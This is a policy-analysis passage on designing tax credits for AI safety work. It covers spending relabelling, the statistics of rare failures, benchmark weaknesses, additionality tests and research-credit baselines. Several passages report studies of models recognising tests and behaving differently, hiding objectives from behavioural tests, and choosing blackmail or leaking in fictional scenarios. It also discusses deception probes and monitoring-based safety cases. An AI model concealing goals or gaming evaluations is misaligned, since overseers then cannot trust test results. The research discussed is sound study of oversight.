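The survey can reveal practices that companies' own documents leave unclear. For example, Google DeepMind said it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the final safety tests and the release, and that its summary of the model had not mentioned them. OpenAI said outsiders finished their safety tests only after the company had made a model widely available to its own staff. These details matter to anyone rewarding a safety test. But four of the nine companies did not respond, and the institute cannot verify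 the answers of those that did. It says it must assume that official reports are truthful, and that it often cannot distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little.

Both exercises rank the leading American developers similarly, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ahead of Meta. Their agreement only modestly supports the ranking, because both rely heavily on what those companies choose to publish. A tax authority could not use either exercise to determine whether a developer spent $10 million or $100 million on safety, or whether it reported the right costs.

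### Relabelled research in China

When a reward depends on spending, some companies relabel their spending without changing their work. Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied a programme that lowered the corporate tax rate for qualifying companies from 25 to 15 per cent. Among other conditions, a company had to spend at least 6 per cent of its sales on research if it was small, 4 per cent if it was medium-sized and 3 per cent if it was large.

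The lower rate applied to all of a company's profits, so companies just below the threshold had a strong reason to reach it. Suppose a medium-sized company has sales of 100 million yuan, profits of 10 million and research spending of 3 million. It needs another 1 million yuan of research spending to qualify, and qualifying will save it 1 million yuan in tax every year. It could spend the 1 million on real research, or relabel some of its office expenses as research at almost no cost.

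Chen and colleagues used tax records to check whether companies had done more research or had relabelled other costs as research. Reported research rose significantly in response to the programme, and unusually many companies were just above the thresholds. Other administrative expenses fell sharply as a share of sales at the same thresholds. Chinese accounts recorded research as a type of administrative expense, so this is what one would expect if companies had relabelled some of those other expenses as research. The researchers used an economic model of companies' choices to estimate that relabelling accounted for 24.2 per cent of reported research.

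The programme still produced real research, and the researchers did not see relabelling as a reason to dismiss it. In their simulations, tax cuts tied to a threshold were more effective than ordinary tax credits where relabelling was common. Their figure of 24.2 per cent is a poor forecast for AI. Officials could examine each frontier developer closely because there are so few, which would reduce relabelling, but the boundary of safety work is probably even less clear than that of research.

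Haykel's tax credit has a similar threshold, set at the previous year's spending. Suppose his imaginary developer, Matrix, spent $39 million on qualifying research last year and $38.5 million this year. It should receive no credit. If it relabels $1 million of routine software maintenance as qualifying research, its reported spending rises to $39.5 million and it collects almost $9.9 million. Arbel thinks developers would have little reason to cheat for modest subsidies, but this credit is nearly ten times the amount relabelled. Chen and colleagues could detect the Chinese relabelling because the tax records also showed which expenses fell. If Matrix reported only a total for safety research, the tax authority would see the $500,000 increase but not the fall in maintenance spending.

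## Measuring whether a system became safer

If the government rewarded Matrix for results, such as how much harder its models had become to misuse, the company would gain nothing by relabelling routine maintenance as safety research. Officials would not have to decide whether training with human feedback counts as safety work, or how to divide the cost of a shared security system. Matrix could also use whatever method reduced the risk most cheaply, including one that nobody had thought of when officials wrote the rules. But somebody has to measure the reduction, and the case for a reward is strongest for severe harms that happen so rarely that a reduction is hard to measure.

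### How many tests show that a failure is rare

Suppose a tester sends a model n harmful requests and the model refuses them all. If the model's true chance of failing on each request is p, and the requests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any failure rate that would make this chance smaller than 5 per cent. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a simple approximation:

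upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 / n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Supporting an upper bound of one failure in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million. If the model fails once during testing, the one-in-a-million bound takes about 4.7 million trials.

Public test sets are much smaller than this. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a perfect score on 520 prompts only puts an upper bound of 0.57 per cent, or about one in 174, on the failure rate. For the largest set it reviews, with 2,100 prompts, the bound is about one in 700. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests would have a 59 per cent chance of a perfect score on the 520 prompts, and 73 per cent on a set of 313.

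Awarding a credit would require detecting an improvement, which is harder still. If a developer halves a model's failure rate from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, and a tester tries 3,000 fresh prompts on each version, the tester should expect about three failures from the old version and one or two from the new one. Nearly a third of the time, the safer version would fail at least as often as the old one by chance, and the developer would get no credit for a real improvement.

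More testing helps when each trial is cheap, but it may not be enough. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found no failures in 100,000 runs for some combinations of model and task, which left too little data to estimate a failure rate. Trials in which experts try to break a model's safeguards cost far more.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a possible way to test for rare harmful behaviour with fewer queries. Researchers estimate how likely each query in a small sample is to produce the behaviour, even where that probability is tiny, then use the most dangerous queries to predict what will happen when the model receives many more. The method assumes that future queries will resemble past ones, which may be reasonable for ordinary customers but is a poor assumption about criminals looking for new ways to elicit harmful behaviour.

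### Why AI tests rarely fit the formula

A tester may have 3,000 prompts but only 30 distinct requests, each reworded 100 times. If a model that refuses one version of a request nearly always refuses the other 99, the tester has learned about 30 requests rather than 3,000. The bound on the failure rate is then closer to 1 in 10 than 1 in 1,000.

Developers' published results are difficult to use for similar reasons. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results that several developers had reported. OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. Google counted a challenge as solved if Gemini succeeded at least once in 5 to 30 attempts, depending on how complex the challenge was. None of these counts can simply replace n in the formula. A reported zero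 per cent is even less informative if the developer leaves out the number of trials or doesn't say whether it rounded the figure. (The study chose one early document from each developer, so it cannot show how common these gaps are.)

The prompts also need to resemble what people ask in practice. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. They found that 79 per cent relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, and only 36 of the 210 distinguished between more and less severe harms. They suggest adjusting a model's refusal rate for how often people make each kind of request:

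estimated frequency of harm = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

A hypothetical model refuses 95 per cent of requests for help with self-harm and 98 per cent of requests for help with fraud. If one request in 10,000 concerns self-harm and one in 100 concerns fraud, the model will help with fraud 40 times as often as with self-harm, even though its refusal rate for fraud looks safer.

This adjustment works for everyday harms but can badly understate the risk from deliberate attacks, because an attacker keeps trying. Someone who can make 3,000 independent attempts against a safeguard that fails once in 1,000 has a 95 per cent chance of getting through. Yu and colleagues also found that 81 per cent of the benchmarks covered only risks that their designers had defined in advance, so most would miss a new kind of failure.

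Many benchmarks don't indicate how much of a difference in scores could be due to chance. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with the help of 29 experts. Only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). A tax authority that paid for a two-point gain on a benchmark without these checks might be rewarding random variation.

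### Safety scores that rise with general capability

A model can also do better on a safety benchmark simply because it is more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens in *Safetywashing*. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and found the single weighted combination that best captured the differences between the models. They used this combination as each model's capability score, and it accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the test scores. They then checked whether safety benchmarks ranked the models in the same order as the capability score did. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are identical, and −100 per cent means one is the reverse of the other.

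| What the benchmark measures | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model's answers match human preferences | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Recognising everyday ethical considerations | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | BBQ Ambiguous | −37% |
| Resisting prompts that people wrote to defeat safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
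| Not repeating a user's own opinion back | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. By that standard, a high score on ETHICS or TruthfulQA mostly showed that a model was capable. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability. A credit based on those benchmarks would reward a developer for training a bigger model, which it already had good reason to do.

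The formula used to measure a property can matter as much as the property itself. A well-calibrated model is right about 70 per cent of the time when its stated confidence is 70 per cent. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, combines calibration error with a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Its correlation with accuracy was 95.5 per cent, but the correlation fell to 20.1 per cent when the researchers measured only calibration error.

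A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions probably does mislead fewer people. But the correlation makes comparing two different models a bad way to find out what safety work achieved. Testing the same model before and after the work would be fairer. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will stick to such a rule voluntarily, because researchers have drifted away from similar rules before, but a government could make it a condition of payment.

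In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks meant to measure the same safety property often ranked the models quite differently. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, some pairs of benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. Benchmarks that used a language model to grade answers tended to agree with one another, and using this method predicted agreement better than covering the same subject. The results were similar for older and newer models. The researchers note that weak agreement may partly reflect how many different things "bias" can mean. A government would still have to choose one benchmark, and its choice could decide which developer it paid.

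They also found that BBQ, a bias benchmark, seems to measure something other than bias. In one question, Maria and John both go to the gym, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might one that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks, yet it is often the only bias result that companies publish when they release a model.

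A benchmark that seems to measure one behaviour may measure several. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined four sets of harmful requests in a widely used safety ranking. Nearly every model passed nearly every item in three of them, so those sets could no longer distinguish between models. On the fourth, HarmBench, the researchers found that a single tendency to refuse could not explain the results of 81 models. They predicted the results better by treating direct requests, requests hidden in longer scenarios and requests for copyrighted text as separate abilities. About a quarter of HarmBench items concern copyright, so a developer could raise a model's score considerably by teaching it not to reproduce song lyrics, without changing its answers about chemical weapons.

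The link with capability is also less consistent for agents, which are AI systems that use tools and take actions. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a small exploratory study, found that models with more general knowledge completed more ordinary tasks. But in the original group of about 20 models, knowledge had almost no relation to resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safeguards), and the more knowledgeable models were somewhat more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios. This last relationship weakened when the researchers added more models. Officials therefore couldn't correct for capability by subtracting a standard amount from every safety score.

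### What happens when a score earns money

A measure that was useful for research can stop being useful once people have a reason to raise it, which is known as Goodhart's law. For example, a developer paid only for refusals could make its model refuse to answer nurses who ask about overdoses. Desai and colleagues found that models that scored better at refusing harmful requests tended to score worse at answering harmless ones. The Chinese standard that Hadfield and Clark describe guards against this by also limiting how many acceptable questions a model may refuse.

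Some scoring rules are easy to exploit. R-Judge, one of the agent benchmarks in the 2026 study, asks a model to read records of what an agent did and label them safe or unsafe. About 53 per cent of the records are unsafe. Because of how the benchmark's main score is calculated, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.69, which would have beaten five of the 21 real models. On AgentHarm, another of the benchmarks, a model gets a good safety score if it tries to carry out a harmful task and fails, so, as Wang and colleagues note, the score cannot distinguish refusal from incompetence.

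Fresh test questions would make cheating harder, but they would have to stay secret from the developer as well as the public. Officials would also need to limit how often the developer could submit a model. A developer that could try 50 slightly different versions and claim credit for the best one would eventually get a good score by luck.

### Behaviour during tests and after release

Keeping a test secret can't prevent a model from working out that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The models' results were equivalent to picking the test from a pair of records, one of each kind, 76 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Within each family of commercial models, the newest did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also found signs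 of this distinction inside all six models it studied.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research found that a model misbehaved covertly more often when they suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less often when they introduced reasoning about being tested. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues that found models' statements about being tested had little effect on what they did. The same paper also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead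 unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

A model's ability to recognise tests matters most when a credit compares one generation of models with the next. If newer models are better at recognising tests, a fall in bad behaviour may mean that they have become safer, or only that they more often detect the test and behave well during it. More trials would not settle the question, because even 3 million clean tests would show only how the model behaves when it detects a test.

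An accurate result can also go out of date, because developers often change a model after testing it. A model that passed as a chatbot might also fail once a customer lets it send emails and run code, and someone might invent an attack that defeats a safeguard that worked during testing. Officials could allow for this by spreading the payment over a year and repeating some of the tests before each instalment. They would also need a rule about which changes to the model or its tools cancel the earlier result. A strict rule would require constant retesting, but a loose one would let the developer collect money for a system that has changed substantially since it was tested.

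### Claims that behavioural tests cannot verify

Seth and Sankarapu argue in their May 2026 position paper, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, that the problem is more fundamental than poor test design. A behavioural test records only what a model does. Suppose one model has a hidden objective (a goal it pursues but conceals) and behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, while another model has no hidden objective. Both produce the same test results, so no number of good results can prove that a hidden objective is absent.

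The paper compares this limit with 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. For each one, Seth and Sankarapu estimate how much access to a model an outsider would need to check its safety claims, and how much access evaluators usually get. They call the difference an "audit gap". In each of their seven main cases, the available access was too limited to check at least one claim. They also argue that speed, national competition and convenience push governments towards accepting the easier evidence.

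The comparison is weaker than the argument about hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 texts against the original wording, and they acknowledge that a company can comply with a law without proving the underlying claim. SB 53, for instance, relies mostly on disclosure. The paper's title therefore overstates what some laws require. With a credit, however, the government would be paying for the claim to be true rather than for the company to publish it.

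Seth and Sankarapu would keep behavioural tests for narrower claims, such as whether a model has a particular capability or resists a specified attack. For other claims, they propose a pilot that adds evidence from inside the model. The developer would start with a claim an outsider can check, such as that the model reliably refuses detailed help with making biological weapons. It would then provide a "probe", a simple statistical tool that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether a request is for that kind of help. It would also identify the internal components that the refusals depend on, by disabling them and checking whether refusals drop. Finally, the developer would show that this mechanism appeared during safety training. An independent verifier would repeat the work in a secure computing environment, compare the results with minimum thresholds set in advance, and publish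 the outcome even if the claim failed.

Defenders of behavioural tests can reply that regulators in any industry rarely get proof that a danger is absent. They approve aircraft and medicines on evidence that serious failure is unlikely, and good tests can provide the same kind of evidence for AI. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand how aircraft fail, and that physics limits the conditions in which they operate, whereas nobody has comparable knowledge of frontier models.

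A more damaging objection, which Seth and Sankarapu consider the strongest against their plan, is that their internal evidence could be just as fragile. A developer could train a model to produce the pattern the probe looks for, even if that pattern had little to do with how the model behaves in use. They respond that three separate kinds of evidence are harder to fake than one, and that if the pilot fails, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support.

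This method is also less reliable when deception is rare. The paper cites probes that caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. If 100 out of a million responses were deceptive, such a probe would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 10,000 honest ones, or about 100 false alarms for each real case. Seth and Sankarapu think parts of the method could work today on models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but not yet in full on the largest models. They say they would change their minds if, within two or three years, ordinary tests routinely caught hidden objectives before release, or if the internal evidence proved no better at identifying misaligned models. For now, their advice to narrow the claims is more useful for designing a credit than their proposed replacement.

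### Counting incidents

Real use provides far more trials than testers can run, which is a reason to reward developers whose models cause few incidents. But incidents can be counted only if somebody notices them. Suppose a developer finds no failures in 3 million conversations, but its monitoring would catch only a tenth of failures. The formula then supports an upper bound on the failure rate of one in 100,000, not one in a million. If the developer doesn't know what share of failures its monitoring misses, it can't calculate a bound.

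Paying developers for low incident counts would also make this monitoring worse. In a hypothetical example, one developer has 15 incidents in a year, searches its records carefully and reports 12. Another has 30, barely looks and reports 3. The credit would go to the second developer, which had twice as many incidents. Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins at outside organisations by reviewing old records, and that review would have cost it money under such a credit.

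To reduce the incentive to hide problems, officials could instead count only the incidents that outsiders discover, or penalise a developer for concealing an incident but not for reporting one promptly. They would also have to adjust for use, since a model with 100 million users will cause more incidents than an equally safe one with a million. These changes wouldn't help much with catastrophes, because careful and careless developers alike normally go a year without one.

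### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It does not rely on any single number. For example, a developer might claim that criminals cannot get serious help with a biological weapon from its model. It would then divide this into smaller claims and support each with its own evidence. These might be that the model refuses such requests, that a separate filter blocks any dangerous answers that slip through, and that nobody can steal the model and run it without the filter.

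Testing each safeguard separately can make a rare harm much easier to reason about. Suppose the model and the filter each fail once in 1,000 attempts. If their failures are unrelated, both will fail together once in a million attempts. The developer could support each one-in-1,000 figure with 3,000 trials without a failure, rather than running 3 million on the whole system. But if wording that gets past the model also gets past the filter half the time, both will fail together once in 2,000 attempts. A reviewer who assumed the failures were unrelated would accept a figure 500 times too low.

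The dispute is therefore about the quality of the argument rather than the score. The developer decides how to divide up the claim and may overlook a route to disaster. Much of the evidence will still come from the same tests, with the same doubts about whether models recognise them. To avoid this problem, a developer can instead assume that the model may be hostile and argue that monitoring and other restrictions would contain it anyway. Seth and Sankarapu accept this as a complement to their own approach, since it limits the risk only while the restrictions hold.

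A safety case is useful for deciding whether to release a model, because it shows assumptions that a benchmark score does not. It is less suitable as a basis for payment, because competent reviewers may disagree about whether its argument is sound, and a credit worth millions would encourage developers to hire people who are good at writing persuasive arguments.

### Which results could earn a credit now

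Payments for safety improvements are best suited to failures common enough to measure. Suppose an independent assessor tries 2,000 new attacks of a specified kind on a model before a repair and another 2,000 afterwards, and the success rate falls from 8 per cent to 2 per cent. If the attacks are reasonably independent, the true fall is probably between 4.7 and 7.3 percentage points. A government offering $200,000 per percentage point could base the payment on the lower figure and pay $940,000. With the same success rates but only 500 attacks each time, the lower figure would be 3.3 points and the payment $660,000, so the developer would have a reason to support a larger test.

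For such a credit, the assessor should choose the attacks, use the same underlying model in the tests before and after the repair, and check that the repaired version still answers legitimate questions. Part of the money should depend on a later test of the system that customers use. Under those conditions, officials could also reward developers for reducing leaks of customer data, or for reducing how often an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page. They would still have to ask whether the developer would have made the repair without the money.

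Developers can too easily raise public benchmark scores or lower incident counts without making anyone safer. Tests of dangerous capabilities can show that a model can help with a cyberattack, but if they don't find that ability, the testers may just not have tried hard enough. No current test could justify paying developers for the absence of hidden objectives or for a lower chance of catastrophe. If a government wants to reward work on those risks, it will have to pay for the work itself, even though it is difficult to decide what counts.

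## Separating extra safety work from what would have happened anyway

Auditors could establish exactly what a developer spent on safety without knowing how much of the work a reward had caused. Suppose a developer's reported safety spending rises from $100 million to $140 million in the first year of a 25 per cent credit. A new law requires $15 million of the increase, another $10 million would have come anyway as the company expanded, and $5 million is ordinary maintenance that the developer has relabelled as safety work. Only the remaining $10 million is extra work that the credit caused.

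| What the government credits | Amount credited | Cost of the credit | Cost per dollar of extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| All safety spending | $140m | $35m | $3.50 |
| The rise over last year | $40m | $10m | $1.00 |
| The rise, minus work the law requires | $25m | $6.25m | $0.63 |
| The rise, minus required work and normal growth | $15m | $3.75m | $0.38 |
| Only the extra work | $10m | $2.5m | $0.25 |

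Crediting all safety work costs fourteen times as much as crediting only the extra work. It gives the developer no stronger reason to do more, because the developer receives 25 cents for each additional dollar of safety work in every row of the table.

In *The Research Tax Credit's Design and Administration Can Be Improved* (2009), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal programmes for Congress, uses "windfall" for credit that a company earns on work it would have done anyway. In the first row of the table, $32.5 million of the $35 million is a windfall. Officials can avoid paying it only if they know what the developer would have done without the credit, and even the developer may be unsure how much its safety budget would have grown.

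### How officials can test for extra work

Carbon markets have years of experience with this problem. A carbon offset certifies that a project has avoided or removed a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions, and a polluter can buy the offset instead of cutting its own emissions. The purchase helps the climate only if the project would not have happened without the money, a condition called additionality. A review of carbon projects by the British government agency Forest Research (2011) lists ten kinds of additionality, and several could apply to AI.

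The simplest test is regulatory surplus, under which officials refuse to credit anything the law already requires. In the example, this removes $15 million and cuts the government's bill from $10 million to $6.25 million. The test errs mainly by approving too much, because companies already do many things that no law requires. For example, a developer could claim a credit for a security test that its banking customers already insist on. The test can also reject too much. Where companies widely ignore a law, a credit might lead to real improvements that the test rules out, though few governments would want to pay companies for obeying the law.

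Officials can also ask whether the work would have paid for itself without credit. The United Nations' Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), the world's largest offset programme, used this test for renewable energy projects (Calel, Colmer and colleagues, 2025, *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*). Its board treated a project as additional if the project's expected rate of return beat a benchmark with the income from selling offsets but fell short without that income.

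In the earlier example, a security test costs $2 million and would save the developer $1.5 million. A 30 per cent credit, worth $600,000, makes the test worth running, so the project passes the financial test. But the $1.5 million is the developer's own forecast of losses from lawsuits and departing customers. If it privately expects to save $2.5 million, it would run the security test anyway. An auditor can check the invoice much more easily than the forecast. Calel and colleagues write that applications to the CDM frequently relied on subjective arguments or left out the underlying data, even though a wind farm's output is easy to measure and price. A financial test for AI safety work would probably approve too much because developers' forecasts are also hard to check. It could also refuse too much if officials turned developers down just because they could afford the work. Alphabet could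 afford almost any safety test, but it might not choose to buy one without the credit.

The CDM's instructions, UNFCCC's *Tool for the demonstration and assessment of additionality*, also let applicants cite barriers other than money. A shortage of qualified evaluators is a real barrier to testing AI models, but a tax credit would do little to remove it in the short run. Applicants can also describe some barrier to almost any project.

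Under a common practice test, officials refuse to credit work that most comparable companies already do. Australia's Carbon Farming Initiative applied this test through a list of activities that were not common practice in an industry or region, according to the country's Climate Change Authority. Officials treated any listed activity as additional if the law did not require it, so they did not have to judge each project. A similar list for AI might include strong protection for model weights, on which companies averaged 17 per cent in Wang and colleagues' scores. It would leave out the marking of AI-generated sound and images, on which they averaged 92 per cent.

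A list costs little to run, but it favours the wrong companies. The first developer to adopt a precaution gets the credit, although it may be the one most likely to have acted anyway. A careless developer that would adopt the precaution only for money gets nothing if its rivals have already adopted it. The list is also unstable because there are so few frontier developers. If there were five, and officials counted a practice as common once half had adopted it, one company's decision could change a practice's status from rare to common.

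Officials can also refuse to pay for work that began before the developer applied for a credit, since that work probably wasn't a response to it. This would sometimes be wrong, because a developer might start early expecting a credit. A larger problem is that developers would learn to delay their safety work. A developer that had planned a security test for March could hold it back until officials approved its application in September, leaving any weakness in place for six months. Officials could avoid this by letting developers register their plans in a day and start work at their own risk. But registration proves only that the developer knew about the credit, not that the credit affected its decision.

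A baseline replaces these yes-or-no answers with an estimate of what the developer would have spent anyway. If its safety budget usually grows by 10 per cent a year, officials might set the baseline at $125 million, which is $110 million plus the $15 million that the new law requires. They would then credit the $15 million spent above the baseline, including the $5 million of relabelled maintenance. But if they expected growth of 25 per cent, the baseline would be $140 million and the developer would get no credit for its $10 million of extra work. Growth rates in AI have been so high and uneven that officials could easily make an error of this size.

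Comparable companies could provide a better baseline than a developer's own past. If eligible developers raised their safety spending by 20 per cent while ineligible ones raised theirs by 10 per cent, the credit might explain the difference. However, a national tax credit would cover all the large American developers, leaving none to compare them with. Chinese and French developers have different customers and obey different laws. They could also copy the safety methods that the credit paid American companies to publish. The credit would then change their spending too, and the comparison would no longer show what would have happened without it.

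### Paying for too much or refusing too much

Combining tests doesn't eliminate errors. Carbon Offset Guide's *What Makes a Higher-Quality Carbon Credit?* warns that any test, however objective it looks, will approve some projects that are not additional and reject some that are. Officials can make one error rarer only by making the other more common.

Suppose developers propose 100 safety projects that cost $1 million each. Without a credit, they would carry out 60 of them and drop the other 40. A lenient test approves 36 of the 40 extra projects, but also 30 of the 60 that would have happened anyway. A strict test approves 20 of the extra projects and only 6 of the others. With a 25 per cent credit, the government spends $16.5 million under the lenient test to get $36 million of extra work, or about 46 cents per dollar of extra work. Under the strict test, it spends $6.5 million to get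 $20 million, or about 33 cents per dollar.

The strict test gives up $16 million of real safety work to save $10 million, even though it looks more efficient. A government that thinks safety work is badly underfunded might reasonably prefer the lenient test. According to Carbon Offset Guide, deciding which error is more acceptable is a political choice.

How strictly officials should screen claims also depends on the reward. Wrongly refusing an offset leaves the climate no worse off than if the scheme had not existed, but wrongly approving one lets a polluter emit another tonne of carbon dioxide in return for a reduction that never happened. Calel and colleagues contrast this with an ordinary subsidy, where a wrong approval wastes money but does not by itself cause more pollution.

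A tax credit for AI safety would work like an ordinary subsidy. If a developer collects $2.5 million for work it would have done anyway, taxpayers lose money but nobody faces a more dangerous model. Permits and legal protection are more like offsets. Under Christoph's plan, a developer with a lower risk multiplier can train more AI with the same number of permits, even if it would have had the same safeguards without the discount. A safe harbour for safety work that would have happened anyway takes a legal claim away from victims and gives them nothing in return. Governments could therefore accept a fairly lenient test for a modest tax credit, but they should demand much stronger evidence before they allow larger training runs or grant immunity from lawsuits.

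A strict test can also discourage the applicants that need the credit. A developer that would do the work anyway has little to lose by applying. But a project that depends on the credit may be barely worthwhile, so a long and expensive application could stop it from going ahead. If officials respond to abuse by adding paperwork, a larger share of the projects they credit may be ones that would have happened anyway.

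### When this year's work raises next year's baseline

Crediting only the rise over last year's spending reduces the bill in the opening example from $35 million to $10 million. But if the baseline is updated each year, most of the incentive disappears.

Suppose the developer spends one more dollar on safety this year and then returns to its original plan. The dollar earns a credit of 25 cents now. It also raises next year's baseline by a dollar, which reduces next year's credit by 25 cents. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, losing 25 cents in a year's time is equivalent to losing 22.7 cents today:

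net gain = 25 − (25 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 2.3 cents

A credit meant to pay a quarter of the cost of extra safety work therefore pays about a fortieth. If the developer spends the extra dollar every year, it receives 25 cents in the first year and nothing afterwards.

The incentive can become negative if a developer's spending has fallen below last year's level, because another dollar earns no credit now but raises the level that next year's spending must exceed to earn credit. A developer that expects to increase its spending again next year would lose 22.7 cents in today's money by spending that dollar now.

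Moving baselines also reward uneven budgets. A developer that spends $120 million every year gets no credit because its spending never rises. One that alternates between $100 million and $140 million spends the same amount on average but collects $10 million in credit every second year. It could do this by bunching equipment purchases and outside tests into alternate years, even if the gaps left its models less safe.

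Haykel's proposal creates a different problem, because a developer that spends more on safety than it did the previous year would earn the credit on its whole safety budget. A developer that raised its spending from $100 million to $140 million would receive $35 million. If it spent $139 million the next year, it would receive nothing, so the $1 million shortfall would cost it nearly $35 million. If it instead raised its budget from $100 million to $101 million, and then by another $1 million each year, it could collect more than $25 million annually. The plan's "maintenance of effort" condition would therefore encourage small, steady increases and discourage a large, temporary effort, such as an emergency programme to repair security flaws.

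### How the US research credit met the same problem

The federal research credit that Congress introduced in 1981 used a moving baseline. According to GAO's *Review of Studies of the Effectiveness of the Research Tax Credit* (1996), companies could claim 25 per cent of their qualifying research spending above a base amount, which was normally their average spending over the previous three years but had to be at least half of the current year's.

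Each additional dollar of research therefore raised the base by a third of a dollar in each of the next three years. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the net gain was:

25 − (25 ÷ 3) × (1/1.10 + 1/1.10² + 1/1.10³) ≈ 4.3 cents

GAO estimated from tax data that companies actually gained 3 to 5 cents per additional dollar between 1981 and 1985. That figure also reflects other complications, such as companies that owed too little tax to use the credit, but the moving baseline was a large part of the problem.

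In *The Research Tax Credit Has Stimulated Some Additional Research Spending* (1989), GAO estimated that the credit had produced between $1 billion and $2.5 billion of additional research over those years and cost $7 billion in tax revenue, which works out to between 15 and 36 cents of research per dollar of lost tax. GAO acknowledged that the long-term benefits of the research could be much larger than the spending itself. It recommended a fixed base that would rise with the size of the economy or another index, and that officials would review periodically.

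Congress replaced the moving average in 1989. The new base depended on a company's average revenue over the previous four years, multiplied by the share of revenue it had spent on research between 1984 and 1988. A company could now increase its research spending without raising its future base.

The reform seems to have helped, at least at first. Gupta, Schmidt and Hwang (2011) estimated in *Structural Change in the Research and Experimentation Tax Credit* that companies qualifying for the new credit did about $2.08 of additional research for each dollar of lost tax. The new baseline may not explain all of that. GAO's 1996 review had already found that half of eight newer studies, mostly of the 1980s, supported a return of at least a dollar of research per dollar of lost tax, well above GAO's own earlier estimate. But GAO thought all eight studies had serious limitations, partly because the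 researchers could not use confidential tax returns.

A fixed baseline becomes outdated. GAO warned in *Information on the Research Tax Credit* (1995) that the credit's baseline could become too generous for some companies and too restrictive for others. In 2009, when the baseline still depended on spending from the 1980s, GAO found that some companies received no credit while others could get up to 13 per cent of their additional spending. A substantial portion of the money rewarded research that companies would have done anyway.

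Congress had meanwhile added a simpler option with another three-year moving base, and many companies now use it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026), its official rate of 14 per cent is worth only about 8 per cent once companies account for the credits they lose later. The older option has a minimum base of half the current year's spending, which applies to nearly all the companies that use it and cuts their effective rate from 20 per cent to 10. The research service concludes that today's credit is no better at targeting additional research than a flat credit on all research.

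A baseline for AI safety would probably become outdated much faster. Suppose officials copied the 1989 formula but used only last year's revenue. A developer that spent $100 million on safety when its revenue was $5 billion would have a ratio of 2 per cent. If its revenue doubled, its baseline would rise to $200 million. It could raise its safety spending to $140 million, including $10 million for work it would not otherwise have done, and still be $60 million short of earning any credit. A developer with shrinking revenue could earn a credit for leaving its safety budget unchanged.

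Officials could instead fix a dollar baseline for three years, then update it in line with the growth of the whole industry's safety spending. A developer's current spending would then have less effect on the credit it could claim later. But if the industry average covered only five developers of equal size, each dollar one of them spent would still raise the average by 20 cents. After four decades of adjustments, the research credit's baseline still needs upkeep to stay accurate, and safety spending is harder to define than research spending.

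### What happened in carbon offset markets

Carbon offsets show what can go wrong when project developers supply the evidence for their own baselines. Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects that had received credits for almost a billion tonnes of emissions, about a fifth of all credits ever issued. They included only studies that used experiments or rigorous observation, such as comparing a protected forest with similar land outside the project. They estimated that less than 16 per cent of the credits represented real reductions.

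| Type of project | Share of credits that represented real reductions |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making refrigerants | 68% |
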